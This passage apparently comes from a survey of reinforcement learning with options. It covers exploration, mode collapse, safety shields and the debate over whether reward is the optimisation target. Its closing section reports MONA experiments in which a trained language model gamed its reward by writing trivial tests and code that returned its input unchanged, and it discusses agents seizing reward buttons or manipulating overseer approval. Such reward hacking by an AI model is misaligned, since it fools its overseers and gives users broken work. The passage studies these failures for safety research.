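An extended action can also be a setting inside a language model that persists as the model generates text. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) applied this idea to mixture-of-experts networks, whose layers contain many sub-networks called experts. For each token, a router in each layer activates only a few experts. The open model gpt-oss-20b, for example, activates four of the 32 experts in each layer.

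In three large models that Shen and Henderson examined, the set of active experts changed at nearly every token. This is a problem if the experts don't all fit in a graphics processor's memory, because the computer must keep loading new ones. Shen and Henderson therefore gave each layer a controller that picks a larger set of permitted experts, such as 16 of the 32, and keeps it until a termination function ends it. The router still chooses four experts for each token, but only from the permitted set.

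Each permitted set is an option, and a layer that permits 16 of its 32 experts has about 601 million possible sets. The controllers learn with the option-critic method, with a penalty for loading new experts replacing the deliberation cost of Harb and colleagues. Each controller bases its decisions on the layer's internal activations and the set currently in use. The reward encourages the modified model to reproduce the original model's output.

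The set changed at fewer than 5 per cent of tokens, down from over 50 per cent, so a set lasted more than 20 tokens on average instead of fewer than two. The modified model kept up to 90 per cent of the original's accuracy on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Keeping only 16 experts per layer in memory would save about 4.7 gibibytes, or 37 per cent.

Having fewer experts to choose from at any moment and having to keep the same ones for longer could each have reduced the model's accuracy. The study aimed to save memory, and rewarding the model for copying the original does little to encourage new behaviour. The model can still produce every token in principle, but restricting the experts can change each token's probability.

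### Options learned by variational methods

To keep options learned from task reward from collapsing, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs*, used variational inference, which approximates a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one. Applied to options, it leads to an objective that adds three terms to the reward at each step:

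reward + f + H(actions) + H(options)

H is entropy, which is high when the agent spreads its choices widely, and f measures how closely the chosen option is tied to the situation and action. Option entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39, for an agent that picks evenly among four options, and 0 for one that always picks the same option. With the weight of 0.05 that Li, Zhang and colleagues used, varied choices contribute at most about 0.07 per step.

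The entropy term discourages one option from taking over, but it does not by itself make options last. The agent may pick a new option at every step, and entropy is highest if it does so regardless of the previous option.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the agent, called VMOC, on ten simulated movement tasks, with four options and ten runs per task. It earned higher returns than six other agents with options and one without, except when balancing a double pendulum. Its advantage was especially clear on two tasks with a humanoid robot, where the state has 376 dimensions and each action has 17. They attribute the advantage to better exploration.

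The comparison does not isolate that cause, because VMOC stores and reuses its experience, while PPO, the agent without options, needs fresh experience for each update. Jong and colleagues had already found in a gridworld that replay could account for gains that researchers attributed to options. A fairer test would include an agent with replay and an entropy bonus but no options, such as soft actor-critic, from which VMOC takes much of its design. The published comparison is also of returns, with no direct measure of which states the agents visited.

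Li, Zhang and colleagues also applied the idea to Llama 3.2, a language model with a billion parameters. Each option is one of six learned codes, and a short sequence of codes represents a way of reasoning. During training, the model is given a problem with its worked solution and answer, picks a sequence of codes, and learns to reconstruct the solution and answer from the problem and the codes. It also learns to predict suitable codes from the problem alone, so it can use them on new problems.

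This stage was ordinary supervised training. The table compares the resulting accuracy, in per cent, with that of models trained on written-out reasoning or on answers alone. The last three tests use problem types absent from the training data.

| Test | Written reasoning | Answers only | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k-Aug (arithmetic) | 60.8 | 28.7 | 37.5 |
| GSM8k-Aug-NL (arithmetic in words) | 55.1 | 28.7 | 43.8 |
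| CommonSense (logic) | 68.2 | 74.9 | 78.1 |
| SVAMP | 66.7 | 44.1 | 31.3 |
| GSM-HARD | 15.8 | 6.8 | 15.6 |
| MultiArith | 99.3 | 69.2 | 62.5 |

The codes did best on the logic test but did worse than training on answers alone on two of the unfamiliar tests. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe 15.6 as the best score on GSM-HARD, although their table gives 15.8 for written reasoning. They propose adding reinforcement learning later. Without it, the language results cannot show how the codes affect exploration, because the model never receives a reward for a solution it tries.

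### Extended actions inside a sequence model

Kobayashi and colleagues used reinforcement learning with extended actions inside the kind of network that underlies language models, but their tasks involved movement rather than text. Both tasks required visiting coloured locations in order. In one, an agent moved around a 7 × 7 grid with eight coloured cells. In the other, a simulated ant robot walked between four coloured areas.

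They first trained a network to predict the next action in recordings of agents that had solved shorter tasks. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for each agent's goal. Even so, a simple classifier could partly decode the current subgoal from the network's internal activations.

They then froze this network and added a second one, the metacontroller, which steers it by changing the activations about halfway through its layers. The metacontroller works with a code z that stands for the current extended action. At each step, it combines a newly proposed code with the old one:

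z ← β × (new code) + (1 − β) × (old code)

When β is close to 0, the extended action continues, and when β is close to 1, a new one begins. The metacontroller learned to switch rarely, and to do so when the recorded agents had turned to their next subgoal, although the training objective required neither. During training it had access to each recording in full, which made the subgoals easier to identify.

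Freezing the first network was essential. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start and then kept the same code for the rest of the episode, much as other methods end up using a single option.

For reinforcement learning, a new policy that sees only the past chooses the codes. The grid task was to complete six pairs of colours in order. The recordings contained each pair but none of the five transitions between pairs that the task required. When the original network chose single moves, it mostly repeated familiar combinations and completed the task about once in a million attempts. If an agent had a reliable extended action for each of the four distinct pairs and picked among them at random, it would succeed once in 4⁶, or 4,096, attempts.

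Real codes are less reliable than that. In the ant world, applying a code for a colour partway through a walk raised the rate of reaching that colour from 23 to 36 per cent. For a transition absent from the recordings, another code raised the success rate from 10 to 24 per cent. These codes came from random samples in other layouts, so the figures may understate what a trained policy could do with them.

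The success rate at the start of reinforcement learning is a reasonable measure of exploration, because the agent has not yet learned from any reward. The full method had the highest initial rate of the methods tested, but the version that picked a new code at every step also started well. Changing the codes therefore helped the agent find rewards even when it held each code for only one step. In the ant tasks of Nachum and colleagues, switching at every step usually made exploration much worse. The comparison between the two versions is not exact, because Kobayashi and colleagues removed persistence from the second version's metacontroller during its training as well, so its codes may represent something different.

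Training the original network's single actions with GRPO, a standard algorithm for language models, failed because the network almost never produced a success to learn from. CompILE, an earlier method for learning extended actions from recordings, also failed.

The tasks suited the method because every solution consisted of subgoals already in the recordings. Kobayashi and colleagues caution that their setting was controlled, and they call reasoning in language models a promising area to try next. Reasoning problems may not divide as neatly into parts the model has already seen.

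## Predicting what an agent will learn from the actions it is given

The available actions affect how often an agent tries each behaviour, so they may also help a designer predict which behaviour it will learn. The prediction assumes that a reward can strengthen a behaviour only after the agent has tried it. This assumption holds strictly for an agent that learns only from its own complete episodes and treats each behaviour separately, and less strictly for other agents.

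### Probability times reward

Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Let τ be a trajectory, the full course of one episode, with probability π(τ) under the current policy and total reward R(τ). The change to the policy's parameters that raises the expected reward J fastest is

∇J = Σ π(τ) R(τ) ∇ log π(τ)

The sum runs over all trajectories the policy can produce, and ∇ log π(τ) is the change that makes τ more likely. The agent cannot compute this sum, so it estimates the sum from episodes sampled with its own policy. A trajectory with probability zero contributes nothing, whatever its reward. If a trajectory occurs once in a million episodes, its reward is multiplied by a millionth, and most batches of experience don't contain it.

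Take the four-step episode with the actions L and R again, and suppose that RRRR earns 1, RLRL earns 2 and every other sequence earns 0. The weight of each sequence in the first expected update is its probability times its reward:

| Available actions | Weight of RRRR | Weight of RLRL |
|---|---|---|
| L and R | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| L, R and the macro-action RR | 0.321 | 0.025 |

With primitive actions, the better sequence has twice the weight of the worse one. Adding RR gives the worse sequence 13 times the weight of the better one, although the rewards and the set of possible sequences stay the same. In a batch of 16 episodes, the chance that RLRL appears at least once falls from 64 to 18 per cent.

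Practical methods usually subtract the average reward first, so that only better-than-average episodes become more likely. This reduces the ratio from 13 to about 10, still in favour of RRRR.

The weights predict the first update but not necessarily the final policy. Suppose the agent keeps one adjustable score per sequence and applies the exact expected update each time. RRRR becomes more likely at first, but once almost every episode succeeds, the agent's average reward is close to 1. RRRR is then barely better than average, while RLRL is better by about 1, so the agent eventually switches to RLRL. An agent that learns from samples may never switch. If the probability of RLRL has dropped to one in a million by then, the agent will try it only about once in a million episodes.

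### When an early choice becomes permanent

*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) reports an extreme case of this in the original four-room version of option-critic, the method that learns options from task reward. The options' internal policies turn small differences in preference into near-certainty. If four actions start out equally likely and one looks better by 0.008, a single update raises its probability to about 71 per cent, and a difference of 0.032 raises it to about 99.9 per cent. The agent then almost never tries the other actions in that state, so it has little chance of correcting a mistake. Liu and Jing call this "policy necrosis".

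To test whether exploration could repair the damage, Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes, copied each one and trained both copies for another 500. One copy continued as before, while the other replaced the action its option chose with a random primitive action 10 per cent of the time. The rewards and the learning rule stayed the same, and Liu and Jing switched off the added random actions for the final test. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal over 350 runs and five versions of the world with different amounts of randomness.

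| Number of options | Trained without added random actions | Trained with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

With one option, the random actions improved the final policy in all 350 runs. With eight, they made it slightly worse.

The number of options also changed the final policy, because an agent with more options usually had at least one good one to choose from. Individual options were no better in larger sets, and each had still committed to a wrong action in about 60 per cent of states. But the chance that every option was wrong in the same state fell from 59 to 4 per cent. The effect did not depend on options lasting longer. In a version with a penalty for every step, Liu and Jing forced the agent to choose a new option at each step. Going from one option to eight still cut the number of steps from 963 to 122, almost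 the same improvement as when options could last for several steps.

These results show that the set of options and the exploration method can each change what an agent learns when the reward stays the same. The near-instant commitment comes from particular settings, although Liu and Jing found that exploration also fixed agents that used neural networks. A less extreme form occurred in Botvinick's four-room world, where agents with doorway options kept to a good route and never learned to use the shorter passage. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning in biology, treats such biases as a general feature of learning from experience and compares them to falling into the "basin of attraction" of an earlier choice.

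### Learning a behaviour without trying it

An agent can learn from experience that another agent or a person has collected. The shadow agent of Nachum and colleagues, for example, learned from a hierarchical agent's experience. A prediction of what such an agent will learn must account for that experience as well as the agent's own actions.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured how much the source of data matters when a language model learns to answer science questions. Two methods trained the model on its own answers, and two used answers from elsewhere. For the same accuracy, the methods that used the model's own answers changed its behaviour less. It made little difference whether a method also learned from wrong answers.

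Value-based methods such as Q-learning can also combine parts of different episodes. If the newcomer walks from the flat to the river on Monday and from the river to the station on Tuesday, Q-learning can join the two walks into a route that the newcomer has never taken as a whole. According to Li and colleagues, in their single-goal problems the agent begins learning about a state only after it has experienced a chain of state-action pairs leading from that state to the goal. These pairs can come from different episodes.

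A neural network can go further and make a sequence more likely without sampling any part that is unique to it, because the same parameters affect many behaviours. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give a formula for this effect. Let Uᵢ be ∇ log π(τᵢ), the change to the parameters that makes trajectory i more likely. After a small update based on trajectory j, the log-probability of trajectory i changes by approximately

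η Aⱼ (Uᵢ · Uⱼ)

where η is the learning rate and Aⱼ is the reward signal for trajectory j. If the product Uᵢ · Uⱼ is positive, rewarding j strengthens i as well.

Suppose an agent keeps two adjustable scores for each of the four steps, one for L and one for R, and starts with equal probabilities. Each step on which two sequences agree adds 1/2 to the product, and each step on which they differ subtracts 1/2. The product for RRRR and RRRL is 1, so rewarding RRRR also makes RRRL more likely, even if the agent has never tried it. The product for RRRR and RLRL is 0, so the first update doesn't make RLRL more likely. For RRRR and LLLL it is −2, so LLLL becomes less likely.

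Large networks have more complicated connections, but Huang and colleagues found that a language model's correct solutions to mathematics problems tended to strengthen each other when they used the same method. Solutions that used different methods had weak or opposing effects on each other. Practising one method therefore seems more likely to strengthen variations of that method than to strengthen a different one.

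### Exploration bonuses and guarantees

An agent has to try a behaviour to learn it, and an exploration bonus can make it try behaviours it otherwise almost never would. Alex Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the example of Montezuma's Revenge. The deep Q-network never leaves the first room, and changing the rewards for items cannot make it leave, because it never gets far enough to receive them. An agent that explores well enough to reach both a key and a sword can learn to fetch whichever earns more.

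Options can provide the missing exploration in the same game. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes Wayfarer, an agent that chooses among 18 primitive actions and 10 options. If it chose uniformly at random, it would pick an option 36 per cent of the time. Once it discovers a new room, it comes to value options more highly than primitive actions. The options then help it learn a precise policy of primitive actions that reliably reaches the room. A designer who looked only at how often the final policy used options could therefore underestimate their influence.

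Exploration bonuses can also change the agent's aim, because the agent learns to collect the bonus. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) compares two bonuses in a small branching world where the agent can move down either branch or stay in place. The agent learned to wait near the top when the bonus rewarded states from which it could reach many different futures, and to stay at the deepest point when the bonus rewarded states that take a long time to reach. Someone who knew only the actions and the task reward could not have predicted either policy.

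Convergence theorems may not solve the problem in practice, because convergence can take a very long time. Ordinary Q-learning converges to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and reduces its step size suitably. Under these conditions, adding extended actions does not change the return the agent eventually earns. But an ε-greedy agent with four actions and ε at 0.1 picks a particular non-preferred action with probability 0.025. If it must do this ten times in a row to discover a better route, it succeeds about once in 10¹⁶ attempts.

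An agent doesn't always need to try everything, because it can skip information that has no bearing on how to earn reward. *Exploration Potential* (2016) defines a measure of exploration that takes rewards into account, and proves that an agent learns to act optimally in the limit if and only if this measure falls to zero.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) offers the practical rule that reinforcement learning typically won't teach a language model to solve problems on which its first 50 attempts all fail. Those failures suggest that success is rare, but they don't show that it is impossible. A model that succeeds on average once in 100 attempts has a 61 per cent chance of failing 50 times in a row, and a longer training run could find and strengthen its successes.

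### Choosing between equally rewarded policies

Predictions are more reliable when several behaviours earn the same reward, because differences in reward then cannot outweigh differences in starting probability. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with rewards of 0 or 1 and under suitable conditions, policy-gradient learning converges to the successful policy closest to the starting policy in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the agent can assign any probability to any sequence, this policy preserves the starting relative probabilities of the successful sequences and gives all others zero probability.

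Suppose RRRR and RLRL now both earn 1. With L and R alone, the agent ends up choosing each half the time. With RR added, it starts out 26 times as likely to produce RRRR as RLRL, so by this result it ends up choosing RRRR about 96 per cent of the time.

A penalty for departing from the starting policy has a similar effect. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty:

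final probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Sequences with equal rewards keep their starting ratio, and a sequence with probability zero stays at zero. If RLRL earns 2 instead of 1, the outcome depends on β. When β is 1, the best policy still produces RRRR about 10 times as often as RLRL. When β is 0.1, it produces RLRL about 850 times as often as RRRR.

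Without a penalty, the starting advantage may grow. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an agent that keeps one adjustable score per outcome. They show that the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the average. If both outcomes earn the same, above-average reward, the likelier one gains faster. With RR added and both sequences earning 1, the terms are 0.214 for RRRR and 0.008 for RLRL, so the ratio of 26 to 1 widens. If every possible outcome earned the same reward, both terms would be zero and nothing would change.

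Sinha and colleagues argue that this concentration occurs regardless of how the agent explores. Exploration can affect which outcome starts with the advantage, however. Their analysis and the theorem of Shenfeld and colleagues idealise the updates differently, so they give different results on whether the ratio grows, but in both the updates favour the sequence that was more likely at the start.

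Experiments show that learning can eliminate most of the alternatives. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained small models to produce valid outputs, using rewards of 0 or 1. For all eight random starting models, the share of valid outputs approached 100 per cent while their variety fell towards zero.

The learning rule can weaken or reverse this tendency. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the outcome's probability, which cancels the advantage that common outcomes have. In the original example, where RLRL earns 2, dividing by the exact probabilities would restore RLRL's two-to-one lead over RRRR, even with RR added. But their method estimates probabilities from a group of samples, and an outcome missing from the group still contributes nothing. With groups of 16, RRRR would keep an advantage of about 2.8 to 1.

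In a test on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, the standard method, GRPO, concentrated on one region even with a bonus for varied choices, while the modified version learned to visit all four. The result supports the prediction that ordinary training discards equally good alternatives. It also shows that knowing the action set and the rewards isn't enough to predict how many of these alternatives an agent will keep.

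*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares two ways to preserve variety in a small language model. One penalises departures from the starting model, and the other repeatedly trains the model on different correct solutions it has already found. On a task called PantryPlan, the model trained with the strongest penalty scored 0.931 for variety among correct solutions, compared with 0.557 for repeated training, and it solved slightly more problems. On MathIR, the same penalty also preserved more variety, but the model solved 21 per cent of problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 82 per cent for repeated training.

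Huang and colleagues begin some training attempts with a suggested solution method, so that the model practises several methods for the same problem. They also adjust the updates to stop one solution method from dominating. At test time, the model gets no outside suggestions, yet its accuracy was up to 13.4 percentage points higher than with other training methods. This is evidence that guided exploration can have a lasting effect, but the gain comes from both changes together.

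### The alignment debate about unexplored actions

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, disagree about how much the sampling argument reveals about an agent's goals. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that agents trained by reinforcement learning will probably not come to value reward for its own sake. He wrote that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by strengthening the kinds of decision that led to it. An agent rewarded for putting away rubbish may come to care about doing that without caring about the reward signal.

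Turner argued that convergence theorems don't guarantee a reward-maximising policy in the real world because their conditions don't hold there. An agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. If a person presses a button to deliver the reward, the agent might never try pressing it, so training would not directly strengthen that action. Turner accepted that an early accidental press could strengthen it, and suggested keeping the button away from the agent until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

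Steve Byrnes commented on Turner's essay that a capable agent may deliberately avoid some experiences, such as dropping an anvil on its own head, which perfect exploration would include. An agent that already cares about completing its task might also avoid an action that would change what it cares about. Richard Ngo noted that incomplete exploration could produce goals other than reward even if the agent didn't deliberately avoid anything.

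Paul Christiano doubted that incomplete exploration would have this result. If reward and task completion differ even in situations the agent encounters, a policy that aims at reward will tend to score higher than one that aims at the task, and training will favour it. Lukas Finnveden similarly argued that an agent whose work is rated by people can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will score highest, so it can benefit from reasoning about reward without taking over the reward button.

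Wei Dai suggested that an agent that receives its reward as an input could become curious about the number and consider trying to increase it. Training might then favour versions of the agent that decide to do so. Quintin Pope objected that if the agent never explores in that direction, there is no gradient towards it. Matthew Gray replied that the parameters may already contain a slight tendency to aim at reward, which training could strengthen. Oliver Sourbut agreed with Pope that training cannot reinforce an action the agent has never tried, except through generalisation, but added that much of the purpose of reinforcement learning algorithms is to explore enough.

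Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a behaviour the agent has tried. An agent that has never touched the reward button may still have reasoned thousands of times about which answer would score highest. If that reasoning helped it earn reward, training could strengthen it even though every visible action was ordinary. A list of available actions is therefore more useful for predicting what an agent may learn to do than why it does it.

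Language models also complicate the argument, because they can learn about rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledges in his essay that starting from such a model changes the initial conditions in a way he had not yet analysed. In 2023, he added a note saying that the essay applies only to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment could predict the effect of pressing a button it had never touched, and choose to press it at the first opportunity.

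## Restricting behaviour through the available actions

A designer can prevent a behaviour by leaving it out of the action set, blocking it when the agent is about to do it, or penalising it in the reward. Relying on training never to sample the behaviour is not enough. For example, to keep a delivery robot from crossing a railway line, the designer could give it only options that keep to the pavement, add a program that stops it at the edge of the track, or subtract from its reward each time it crosses.

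### What each method guarantees

If no combination of the remaining actions crosses the track, the robot stays off it during training and afterwards, whatever reward lies on the other side. But the robot also learns nothing about the track, so if someone later adds the action "go straight ahead", nothing in its training discourages it from using that action there.

The designer must also find every way the agent could produce the unwanted result. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) consider low-risk action sets a sensible precaution for well-understood jobs, such as managing a data centre's workload. Outside such jobs, there are usually many ways to do the same thing. For example, an agent with no command for deleting a file may still be able to overwrite it.

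A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions as they come up. While it is running, it protects as well as a restricted action set, provided its rules and its model of the environment are correct. The unsafe behaviour may return if someone switches the shield off. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) notes that under an ordinary shield, which labels each action safe or unsafe, the agent receives no information about the rejected actions. It updates its policy as if it had chosen the safe actions itself, so it may never learn to avoid the unsafe ones.

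A penalty allows the behaviour during training, because the agent has to experience the penalty to learn from it. After training, the agent needs no extra program, but how cautious it is depends on the expected penalty. If crossing the track saves time worth 0.2, and a camera detects one crossing in ten and triggers a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is only 0.1 and the robot learns to cross. Lagrangian methods set a limit on violations and adjust the penalty during training to meet it.

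| Method | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the behaviour out | Prevents it, unless other actions can combine to produce it | Prevents it while the action set stays the same |
| Block it | Prevents it if the shield's rules and model are correct | Prevents it while the shield is running |
| Penalise it | Allows it while the agent learns | Usually makes it rarer, with no guarantee |

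### Safe option-critic and affordances

Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, applied a kind of penalty to options that an agent learns for itself. They started from option-critic and treated unpredictability as a sign of danger. Their agent maximises

Q(s, o) − ψ × E[δ²]

where s and o are the first state and option of an episode, and ψ sets how cautious the agent is. The prediction error δ is the difference between the agent's value estimate and the reward it then receives plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The penalty changes the options' internal policies but not their termination functions.

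The test environment was a four-room grid with a patch of slippery cells, where each step earned a random reward between −15 and 15. The average reward was zero, the same as on ordinary cells, so an agent maximizing only expected return gained nothing by going around the patch. The ordinary option-critic agent took the shortest route, through the patch. The agent with ψ set to 0.05 went around it, and its returns varied less over 200 runs.

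With the best setting for each of three Atari games, the average score rose from 2,285 to 2,711 in Ms. Pac-Man, from 761 to 925 in Amidar and from 16,881 to 17,642 in Q*bert. The Q*bert gain is small enough that it could be due to chance, given how much scores varied over the 100 test games. Too much caution lowered the score in Q*bert, to 1,478 at ψ = 0.15.

Unpredictability is an imperfect measure of harm. In Ms. Pac-Man, some of it comes from collecting bonus items, which is harmless. A robot that scratches the floor the same way on every trip, without losing reward, produces no prediction error once it has learned the trip.

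Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, narrow the action set instead. They give each action an intent, the outcome it is meant to have, and call the action an affordance of a state if its actual outcome there is close enough to the intent. "Move left" is an affordance everywhere except where there is a wall immediately to the left. An affordance can still be a bad choice, such as making coffee at a coffee machine when it would be better to sleep.

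The planner treats every action outside the set as impossible, which saves computation but can exclude needed actions. In a 19 × 19 grid, with 25 to 200 recorded trajectories, sets of intermediate size produced the best plans, because large sets required the planner to estimate too much from little data and small sets left out useful moves. Larger sets became better with more data.

Khetarpal and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict which actions would achieve an intent. They suggest that affordances could serve as the initiation sets of options. A designer could then choose intents with safety in mind, but any mistake by the network would change what the agent can do.

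### Estimating the safety of a whole option

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) apply a shield to options in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*. They build on probabilistic logic shields, which use logical rules to calculate the probability p(s, a) that primitive action a is safe in state s. Checking only one step can miss later dangers. For example, accelerating towards a green light is safe at that moment, but may leave too little room to brake if the light changes.

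They define the safety of an option as the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps. An option with three steps whose safety probabilities are 0.99, 0.9 and 0.99 has a safety of about 0.88. If an option can follow several paths, its safety is the average of their products, weighted by the probability of each path. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the risks at different steps of a given path are independent.

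The safety P(s, o) of option o from state s also has a step-by-step form:

P(s, o) = E[ p(s, a) × ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × P(s′, o) ) ]

Here s′ is the next state and β(s′) is the probability that the option stops there. Later risk counts only if the option continues, in which case the safety of this step is multiplied by the safety of the remaining steps.

The agent can learn these values without a model of the environment. After each step, it moves its estimate for the current state and option towards the value that the formula gives for the state it reached. A table or neural network called the safety critic stores the estimates. These estimates do not depend on how the agent chooses among options, so designers can train the critic beforehand on experience from any policy over options, or alongside the agent's policy.

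The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the policy is equally likely to pick either of two options, with safeties of 0.95 and 0.05, the agent picks the risky one 5 per cent of the time. The shield rules out only options whose estimated safety is exactly zero.

Learning can therefore counteract the shield. If reward raises the policy's own probability for the risky option to 99.9 per cent, the shielded agent picks it about 98 per cent of the time. The shield also compares options only with each other, so if every option has a safety of 0.1, the probabilities don't change.

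Ascari and colleagues prove that if every option ends within N steps, applying the formula repeatedly gives the same answer from any starting guess within N rounds. After k rounds, the results from two starting guesses differ by at most the probability that the option is still running after k steps, which is zero once k reaches N. The theorem shows that option safety is well defined and that an agent with an exact model could compute it. It does not bound how often the agent acts unsafely or the errors of a critic that learns from samples.

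### Tests in a simulated city

The experiments used LogiCity, a simulator in which an agent moves through a grid of streets from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The agent earns a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Half the episodes take place at school time, when pedestrians occupy the shortest route. Breaking a safety rule ends the episode. The agent has four options, one for each direction, and each option takes it to the next intersection.

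The large map has 43 × 43 cells and a military zone that is always forbidden, so the safe route at school time is a long detour. The small map has 23 × 23 cells and simulates inertia: with probability 0.3, the agent repeats its last move instead of the one it chose. Ascari and colleagues trained every agent with PPO for 500,000 steps, using ten random seeds. The table shows how many fewer violations the agent with the option shield committed than other agents that learned the task.

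| Map | Compared with | Critic trained beforehand | Critic trained alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options without a safety measure | Near-zero violations | 87% fewer |
| Large | Options with a Lagrangian penalty | Near-zero violations | 83% fewer |
| Small | Options with a Lagrangian penalty | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Small | Options with a fixed penalty | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Small | Primitive actions with a one-step shield | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

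The shielded agents also learned near-optimal routes quickly on both maps. Penalties worked poorly on the large map. In the runs that Ascari and colleagues used to choose settings, every fixed penalty from 0.1 to 1 left the agent with a return of zero and about 140 violations. The agent with no penalty solved the task, so the penalties probably discouraged exploration before the agent found the goal.

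The chosen Lagrangian penalty gave a return of 0.60, roughly what an agent earns for reaching the goal in 100 steps, but allowed 773 violations. Settings that adjusted the penalty faster reduced violations to about 210 but also reduced the return to zero. On the small map, agents earned returns of about 0.7 with either penalty, committing 77 violations under the Lagrangian penalty and 94 under the fixed one.

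The agent with primitive actions and a one-step shield rarely broke a rule on the large map, but it never learned to reach the goal, so only the small map allows a fair comparison between checking single moves and checking whole options. Inertia partly explains the result on the small map. A one-step shield lets the agent move to a cell next to a pedestrian, and there is then a 30 per cent chance that inertia carries it forward before it can turn away.

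The conditions favoured the shield, because the safety rules were correct and the sensors made no errors. Ascari and colleagues don't report how many violations occurred while collecting the experience used to train the critic beforehand. They also didn't test the agents with the shield switched off. The agents may have learned some caution of their own, since a violation ended the episode without a reward, but the experiments don't measure this.

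### Four limits of restriction

An option's learned internal policy can include behaviour that the higher policy isn't allowed to choose. Suppose the delivery robot's higher policy can choose only "go to the shop" or "go to the depot", and the robot learns how to carry out each option with a penalty of 1 per step. If the depot is 12 steps away by pavement and 7 across the track, the robot learns to cross the track when it carries out "go to the depot". To prevent this, the designer has to restrict the primitive actions inside each option as well as the options themselves, which a hierarchy of abstract machines makes possible.

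Safety estimates also go out of date as learning changes an option's internal policy, because they describe the policy that produced the data. Ascari and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their options fixed, and left open how to learn options safely.

Options that are safe individually can cause harm in sequence. A household robot can safely open the garden gate or let the dog out, but if it does both, the dog can reach the road. A safety critic that observes the gate could learn that letting the dog out is dangerous while the gate is open. It would still rate opening the gate as perfectly safe, because the formula excludes everything that happens after an option ends. For the same reason, it would rate an option as perfectly safe even if it led to a state where every available option is dangerous. If those options are equally unsafe, the shield has no effect.

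A restriction may remove the safe response to a rare event. In LogiCity, the primitive action "stop" is always safe under the rules, but the four options don't include it. This does little harm in the experiments, where the agent's position and the school-time signal are enough to learn which streets are dangerous. But if a child ran into the street while the agent was carrying out an option, the agent would need to stop and would have no way to do so. A network that learned affordances from ordinary traffic might likewise exclude emergency braking, because it never achieved anything useful in the training data.

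Checks made only between options miss what happens while an option is running. Suppose each step of a 20-step option carries an independent 1 per cent risk of an accident. The risk over the whole option is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. A check with a 5 per cent limit would approve the option if it covered only the first step, and a check of only the start and end points might find no risk at all.

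The option shield of Ascari and colleagues counts the full 18 per cent, but only as a forecast. If something goes wrong on the third step, the agent doesn't choose again until the option ends. Interrupting options would let the agent react sooner, but could also bring back excluded behaviour.

### Withholding credit for later outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues change which actions training reinforces, without changing which actions are available. They address reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. An exploit may take several steps, each of which looks harmless. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end reinforces all the steps that led to it, including the ones that set up the exploit.

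Their method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), trains each step to maximise only

immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what follows. The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer recognises each step as helpful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives the agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a step look more useful than it is.

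The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that involved a language model, both methods received the same step rewards.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on the training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both agents tried the exploit during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

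In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

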